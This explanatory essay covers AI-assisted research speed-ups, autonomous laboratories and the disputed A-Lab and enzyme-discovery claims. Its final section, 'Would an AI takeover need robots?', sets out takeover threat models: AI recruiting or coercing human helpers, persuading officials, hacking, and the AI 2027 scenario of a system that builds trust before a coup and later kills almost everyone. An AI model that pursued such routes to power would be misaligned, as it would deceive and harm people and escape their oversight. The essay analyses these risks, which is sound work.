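Suppose a research project takes 100 days, divided as follows. The numbers are invented, and real shares vary a great deal between fields.

| Stage | Days | What AI can do without better robots |
|---|---|---|
| Reading earlier work | 10 | Most of it, very quickly |
| Designing experiments | 10 | Most of it, very quickly |
| Bench work | 45 | Give instructions to people or simple machines |
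| Waiting for reactions or growth | 25 | Very little |
| Analysing results | 10 | Most of it, very quickly |

AI can already analyze laboratory data very quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test that gave the company's Claude Opus 5 model a contract laboratory's raw chemical measurements and a two-sentence prompt. The model returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%.

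Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine, applies to research too:

Speed-up = 1 / (*t*/*a* + *b*/*c*)

Here *t* is the share of time spent thinking (reading, designing and analysing) and *b* is the share spent on bench work and waiting. Thinking becomes *a* times faster, and bench work and waiting become *c* times faster. In the example, *t* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.7. If thinking becomes instant and nothing else changes, the speed-up is 1/0.7, or 1.4, and the project still takes 70 days. If bench work and waiting also become three times faster, the speed-up is 4.3 and the project takes 23 days.

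The second figure is optimistic because it counts waiting as part of the bench work, and robots can't make cells grow faster. If machines do the handling three times as fast, it takes 15 days instead of 45. The 25 days of waiting remain, so the project takes 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5.

The result also depends heavily on the field:

| Share of bench work and waiting | Instant thinking only | Bench and waiting three times faster as well |
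|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Protein design is near the top of this table. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing one from scratch has historically taken months, while making and testing the designs still takes weeks. If design took twelve weeks and making and testing took four, instant design would make the whole project four times faster. Two outside firms made and tested Claude's designs, so Anthropic didn't need robots of its own.

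Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but better thinking can also mean fewer wasted experiments. If a project needs only a fraction *w* of the usual rounds of experiments, the speed-up becomes

Speed-up = 1 / (*w* × (*t*/*a* + *b*/*c*))

Halving the number of rounds would raise the speed-up from 1.4 times, with instant thinking alone, to 2.9 times, even with no improvement at the bench. But this works only for experiments that must be done in sequence. If a laboratory tests 100 designs side by side, leaving out 50 bad ones saves materials but hardly any time.

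### Arranging the work to suit simple machines

A household robot must handle whatever is in the house, but a laboratory can choose its equipment and put everything in a fixed place. Much automated biology therefore uses plastic plates of a standard size, with rows of small wells. A machine called a liquid handler puts a measured amount of liquid into each well. Because every plate has the same shape, a robot arm with a simple gripper can then move it.

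The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has built a laboratory in Boston on this principle. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each of its movable carts holds one type of instrument and a robot arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. Engineers can rearrange the carts for a different job. Customers can send experiments to this cloud laboratory over the internet, and a language model can write such orders as easily as a person can.

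Other laboratories use mobile robots. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) had one robot work between a chemical reactor and an analysis machine, and clean the reactor between runs. The equipment needed few changes, so people could still use it. According to the University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!*, the system is meant for late-stage development of drugs and farm chemicals.

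The robot's yields and purity matched a human chemist's. From its timings, Brass and colleagues estimate that a robot running several reactors day and night could do 12 times as many reactions a week as a person. It wouldn't have to move quickly, because the 168 hours in a week are about four times a 40-hour working week, and the extra reactors could supply the remaining factor of three.

Existing machines limit what a laboratory can do with a language model. AutoLabs is a language-model system that turns a chemist's plain instructions into commands for laboratory machines. R&D World reports that the final version loaded its instructions successfully every time for four of five test experiments, but the physical robot could fully carry out only two. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) argues that most earlier systems just add a model to existing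 machines, which confines them to a single goal and a well-defined series of steps. It presents AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA and RNA work that can change its procedure according to the state of its instruments.

### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

An autonomous laboratory is one in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out with little human handling. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders, including possible battery materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it a list of materials that calculations predicted to be stable. It then worked in a loop:

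1. A machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each target, based on similar materials.
2. Robot arms moved the samples between three fixed stations, which mixed the powders, heated them and measured them with X-rays.
3. Other models worked out from the X-ray pattern what the sample contained.
4. If the target made up no more than half of the sample, a planning program used the results so far to propose a different recipe.

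The A-Lab ran for 17 days and tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. By the corrected count, it made 36 of 57 targets, 30 from the first set of recipes and six only after the planning program intervened.

This is some of the best evidence that software can reduce wasted experiments. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target, so there was plenty of waste to remove. The planning program recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, and skipped recipes whose results it could already infer. This cut the number of recipes worth considering by up to 80%. Most projects would save less, but if one could skip four-fifths of its rounds this way, *w* would be 0.2, and instant thinking would give a speed-up of 7 instead of 1.4.

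According to Chemistry World, the original paper claimed more, reporting 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, a 71% success rate. Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, said there were "very serious problems" with the analysis. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to help him examine it, and they published a full critique with several colleagues.

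That critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One problem was that the predictions left out disorder. They gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. A sample can therefore look like a newly predicted compound when it is actually a known disordered one.

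Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. But VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes him conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray patterns. *Nature*, which had published the paper, eventually corrected it. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They analysed the patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

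The critics were right about novelty, the most exciting part of the claim. The corrected success rate of 63% is still good for a machine working on targets it had not tried before. The robots handled the samples well enough, and the main errors were in determining what they had made and whether anyone had made it before. This analysis is thinking work, so I expect better AI to help, but the A-Lab's experience is a reason not to assume that the analysis will take no time.

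*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now repeats its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still set the direction and maintain the machines. If a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one instrument so that the robots could press its start button.

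Suppose thinking takes 30% of research time and bench work takes the rest. If bench work became a hundred times faster but people still did the thinking at their old speed, research overall would be only 3.3 times as fast.

### Language models in charge of biology experiments

The most detailed recent test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), used Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston to look for a cheaper mixture of ingredients for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a liquid extracted from cells instead of in living cells. The paper contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments.

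GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. A program rejected any design the machines could not carry out. The laboratory ran the experiments and returned the measurements, and GPT-5 interpreted them and designed the next round. In six months, Smith and colleagues completed six rounds and tested nearly 30,000 mixtures.

| | Previous best | GPT-5's best | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
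| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 | −40% |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g | +27% |

Ginkgo's staff also contributed to this result. They prepared and loaded the materials, and they changed some of the stock liquids after early results varied too much between identical wells. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, two of the most expensive ingredients. Before the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, but with so many changes at once, we can't tell how much of the jump came from the model.

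The winning mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, which people had to test by hand. It made only 0.29 grams per litre in the standard plates that the robots used for most of the search, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. The plates were still useful for comparing mixtures, but a result from a container that suits robots may not hold in the container people want to use.

The six rounds also took six months, even though six reactions in a row, at the planned 20 hours each, would take only five days. The rest of the time must have gone on preparing materials, running 480 plates and improving the process. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reasonably calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. The experiment shows that a language model can direct a long search through mixtures of liquids, which is the kind of work automated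 laboratories do best.

*BioMARS* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent writes the plan, a second translates it into robot commands, and a third watches for mistakes through cameras and other sensors. The system grew cells at least as well as people did by hand, judged by the cells' survival and consistency. Growing cells is repetitive but takes some care, so this result is more encouraging for robots than success at another liquid-mixing task would be.

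Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist built for drug discovery. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system chose questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and used the results to revise its understanding. Ross King, who led the work, expects automated laboratories like this to be much faster than today's. For now, King and a co-author think these laboratories will take over routine cycles of experiments while people decide what is worth studying.

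### Can AI turn a beginner into a laboratory worker?

Laboratories could also do without dexterous robots by having people follow an AI's instructions. Trained technicians already do this kind of work for human scientists, so a company with enough money can hire them. It would be a much bigger change if AI could make untrained people equally useful.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks in a real laboratory without human guidance. The main measure was how many participants completed a core set of three tasks.

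Only four people with language models managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), so there was no significant difference. There were some signs of a smaller benefit:

- **Growing cells:** 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance.
- **Partial progress:** a larger share of the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
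- **All tasks together:** a later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Only nine people completed the core set, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but its results make a very large benefit unlikely for the models of that time. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques that are hard to put into words.

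Clumsy hands were not the only problem, though. For one task the models often gave wrong designs and recommended the wrong materials, which are errors of knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit. The trial also says little about trained technicians, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. (Hong and colleagues were mainly concerned about misuse, which raises the separate question of whether a hostile AI could rely on human helpers.)

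### Discovery in a DNA database

Some discoveries begin with data that others have already collected. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced the first results of the company's new biology laboratory. The laboratory's scientists had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology.

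Normally, a program searches a DNA database for features that researchers have specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to include. Experts can spot these by reading the sequences, but there are far too many for them to read. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wanted to see whether language models could read the sequences instead.

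*人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude, working in parallel for 21 hours, narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. An agent found a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats beside one enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent compared it with known families, searched the literature and passed the finding to people for review.

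Anthropic hopes that searches like this can reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. But human scientists did the laboratory work that followed. They confirmed that the repeats are active and produce a set of short RNA molecules, but did not find out what the system does. Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that its usefulness, if any, is therefore unclear.

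Other researchers soon disputed that the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a Spanish biologist, says he described the same system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). He had worked on it with a team at the University of Copenhagen, which had not published the finding. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more than they suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

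If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21 hours leave out some of the human thinking that made the search succeed. If he is right only about having found the system first, the search still shows that AI can find in a day something that specialists considered worth studying for years. Either way, the search is only the first part of the research. A computer can check a proof as soon as a model has written it, but a DNA sequence doesn't reveal what an enzyme does in a living cell. That takes experiments, which Anthropic's scientists still have to do by hand.

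## Would an AI takeover need robots?

In the laboratory, people carry out the physical work that AI plans, and they could do the same for an AI system that was trying to seize power. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. AI could probably gain that control with few robots or none, but it could not do without people until machines could run its power stations, mines and chip factories. Slow progress in robotics therefore gives more protection against extinction than against a loss of control. (Whether AI systems would ever attempt a takeover depends on their goals, which is a separate question.)

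### Power without self-sufficiency

Arguments about takeover often treat gaining decisive power over people, keeping it, and running an economy without them as one thing. Human rulers can do the first two without the third. A junta can seize a country in a day and hold it for decades while depending on farmers, electricians and soldiers. Of the three, only running an economy without people clearly requires machines that can do physical work.

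Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The term covers the software and the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind it. Robots would first have to maintain the existing power stations and data centres. More efficient software could make room for extra copies for a while, but eventually the machines would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips, and build new buildings and power plants.

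In early 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably would within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. This is the best reason to think that slow progress in robotics would delay a takeover. But this danger deters only systems that need to keep running to achieve their goals and that correctly judge how much they depend on people. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

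### How many people does AI depend on?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production, count the people at each stage and track how the number changes.

Much of the work is repairs in awkward places. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, has listed fixing overhead power lines and underground cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failed servers among the jobs that few if any robots can do. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip plants. People are there because equipment breaks down and because some machines need particular settings, which staff often know from experience and haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and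 textbooks left behind.

Cotra replies that chip companies have a financial reason to train AI on this unwritten knowledge before any takeover, and that more capable AI might work out the missing parts by trial and error. The second claim is harder to test, and mistakes in a chip plant cost much more than mistakes in software.

Automation could also leave many rare tasks to people. If 30 million people now do this work and machines take over 99% of it, the remaining 1% would still occupy 300,000 people. Lee would expect the number to be higher, because someone who deals with rare faults at a mine in Chile can't also deal with rare faults in Taiwan.

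Because AI would depend on so many workers, humanity has some leverage, but only if the workers know what is happening and can act together. A technician who replaces a failed server has no obvious way to tell whether it serves a hospital or a hostile AI. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Even tens of millions of workers would be less than 1% of humanity, though they would need food, medicine and transport from many others.

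### Acting through money, computers and other people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could still overpower humanity, even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, mainly because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be more than 100 times as many as the people in the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

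These copies could earn money, break into computer systems and recruit people through deception, threats or honest offers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. People could switch off the servers, so the AI systems would need somewhere safe to run. Human allies might rent or buy property for them, which would look like any other business.

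Although this scenario starts without robots, Karnofsky expects the AI systems to later acquire enough weapons, robots or control over other people's equipment to defeat everyone else. If they couldn't take over existing weapons, they would have to get people to make new ones, and slow progress in robotics would hold them back at that stage.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also treats human labour as a route to power, alongside hacking and money. Carlsmith counts an AI system as deployed once it has real influence on the world, even if only through people following its instructions. He worries mainly that companies and governments will deploy systems that seem to behave well, either for profit or because a rival might deploy them first. Unlike a household robot that kept injuring cats, a system that gave excellent advice would sell whatever its long-term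 goals.

Sceptics reply that advice alone doesn't get things built. One commenter on Understanding AI points out that a million fast AI systems designing a rocket would still need physical experiments. Another answers that an AI with money could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. Using people removes the need for robots, but it doesn't make a test flight any quicker.

### How well can AI persuade people?

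Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text conversations with online participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

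The same team then gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. But among people the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

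Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether chatbots could sway people covertly instead. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots subtly argued against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation openly about the policy moved support by 21 points.

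One reason was that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added prompts about economic topics, but 40% of the people with a covertly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. This can't explain the whole difference, though. On the researchers' full scale of attitudes, the covert chatbots had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If they had no effect on the 40%, the effect on everyone else was

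0.034 ÷ 0.6 = 0.057

or about a sixth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Together, the studies suggest that AI can change people's minds when they are willing to discuss a subject with it, but has trouble doing so secretly in everyday use. That makes it less likely that AI could gain power by gradually steering the public through chatbots. The findings apply less to a few officials who ask an AI for advice every day, because they would raise the important subjects themselves.

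Neither study tested whether AI can get people to do something dangerous or illegal, or keep them loyal for years. Since the effects faded, an AI would probably have to keep in contact with its supporters. Paying people might be more reliable, since it doesn't require changing their political views. Many people already work for companies whose owners they have never met.

### Weapons, soldiers and keeping control

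A machine doesn't need skilled hands to threaten people. Armies already use large numbers of drones, most of them under human control, and flight is a skill that robots learn well in simulation. In *Domination*, Butterick uses the phrase "Skynet fallacy", after the AI in the *Terminator* films, for the idea that a hostile AI would build humanoid soldiers even when simpler and cheaper methods were available. The slow development of laundry robots is therefore weak evidence about automated weapons. But an AI that controlled drones would still need people to build, load and repair them.

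Automated weapons may matter more for keeping power than for gaining it. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that rulers depend on soldiers who can refuse orders, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. Companies and governments also stop working if enough of their staff leave. Fisher mainly worries that automation would free human leaders from these limits, but it would free an AI from them too. Without machines to replace soldiers and police, an AI would need many people to keep obeying it, knowingly or not.

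Ajeya Cotra describes a stage, well after AI first becomes self-sufficient, when every country relies wholly on an automated military and AI could trivially take over if it tried. Armies may start taking AI's advice much sooner. In the short version of *AI 2027*, the US government deploys AI throughout the military to improve decisions and efficiency, partly because it is competing with China.

### Using people to build the robots

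The full *AI 2027* scenario clearly distinguishes gaining control from replacing people. By December 2027, a fictional AI called Agent-5 advises senior American officials and is becoming indispensable. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it continues to build trust. The scenario describes this as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, even though there is no robot army at that point. According to the scenario's notes, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

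In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the robots are built after people lose control of AI. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where high salaries attract workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Agent-5, an AI system, directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The AI systems kill almost everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lost control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they wait until AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without us.

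The *AI 2027* production figure of a million robots a month looks too high. It amounts to 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Epoch AI considers plausible by the end of 2030. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because *AI 2027* includes other types of robot and assumes that a superintelligence manages construction. If production took ten years longer to reach that level, people in the scenario would live longer but still wouldn't regain control.

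In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe more generally how AI might expand physical production. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robot factories to build more robot factories, and finally very small machines to build things faster than large ones can. The first stage needs only better software, so it could begin before robots are any good.

Their estimate for that stage multiplies three rough factors. Better coaching might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might double the workforce:

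2 × 3 × 2 = 12

which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output. The first two factors come from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. That shows what is possible, but not that instructions from an AI would get everyone there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, similarly suggests in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent systems could coach unskilled people through construction work by phone. The laboratory trial in which language models gave novices no significant help is discouraging, but those models were much weaker than a superintelligence and did not watch the novices continuously.

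### Could new technology replace robots?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think the state of today's robots hardly matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, discusses technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. If such an AI could invent something far better than motors and metal hands, forecasts based on present-day robots would be irrelevant.

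The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that one of the book's premises is that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. That premise doesn't depend on the further claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something that led to our destruction.

The chess comparison shows how one-sided a contest can be, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI could develop new technology. That takes physical experiments, which a chess program doesn't need in order to practise. Davidson and Hadshar think the development of some technologies may not speed up until robots have expanded industry, because research needs physical equipment. They therefore expect very small machines to come last, though they allow that AI might develop them sooner.

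Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI could skip ordinary robots. She imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Living things prove that small self-copying machines are possible, and some bacteria double in hours, but we can't infer from them how long it would take to design a machine that could help run a power station. Lee thinks that might take decades, even with very capable AI.

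AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 make superhuman reasoning more plausible, but they are weak evidence for this route because they required no experiments. This route is the hardest to assess, and slow progress in robotics can't rule it out. The early work would still need human hands or existing laboratory machines.

### What slow robotics delays

| Scenario | Who does the physical work? | Effect of slow robotics |
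|---|---|---|
| AI gains control as a trusted adviser | People in their usual jobs | Almost none |
| AI uses money, hacking and recruited helpers | People, possibly robots later | Delays it only if AI needs new weapons or equipment |
| AI rules while people maintain its infrastructure | People | Almost none; may prolong it |
| AI rules by force against widespread resistance | Automated weapons and whoever maintains them | Some delay, less for drones |
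| AI survives after killing everyone | Robots or a new technology | Long delay, unless new technology replaces robots |

One reader of Understanding AI suggests banning robots that can do physical jobs that only people can do now, so that computers still need us to maintain them. Such a ban could preserve a real obstacle to human extinction. But it would do little to stop an AI that governed through willing officials and paid workers, and it would give up the benefits of robots. The people an AI still needed might also suffer, since it could coerce them instead of bargaining with them.

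### Would a late build-up give less warning?

If good robots arrive late, AI could by then be much more capable and ready to design them, plan their factories and control them from the first day. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology but abundant AI labour, the number of robots might double in about a year, compared with six years for the last doubling worldwide. They also expect production to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

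We can work out how much warning the build-up would give. Suppose people notice it when the robots reach 1% of the number that AI would need to be self-sufficient. The number must then grow a hundredfold, which takes

log₂(100) = 6.6 doublings

| Doubling time | Time from 1% to the full number |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 months | 1.7 years |
| 1 month | 7 months |

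A late, fast build-up would therefore leave less time to react once it had begun, but it could leave more time overall. If robots arrive ten years later but multiply four times as fast, people gain ten years before the build-up and lose five during it. The value of the extra time depends on whether people use it to make AI safer or become more dependent on it.

Factories, mines and power plants are hard to hide, but people may not see them as a warning. In *AI 2027*, the robots bring cures, wealth and an end to poverty, and public trust grows with each week that passes without trouble. Governments would also have reasons to keep building. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. That prospect would make it hard for any rival to stop first.

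The number of robots would also be a poor guide to how close AI was to surviving without people. Cotra expects a confusing period in which machines do most of the work and nobody knows whether the remaining people can be replaced. Lee would especially watch humanoids, because specialised machines usually leave a person to do the last 1% of a job. Counting people, as Cotra wants, would measure AI's dependence on them more directly, but it would give no warning of an AI that took control while it still needed them.
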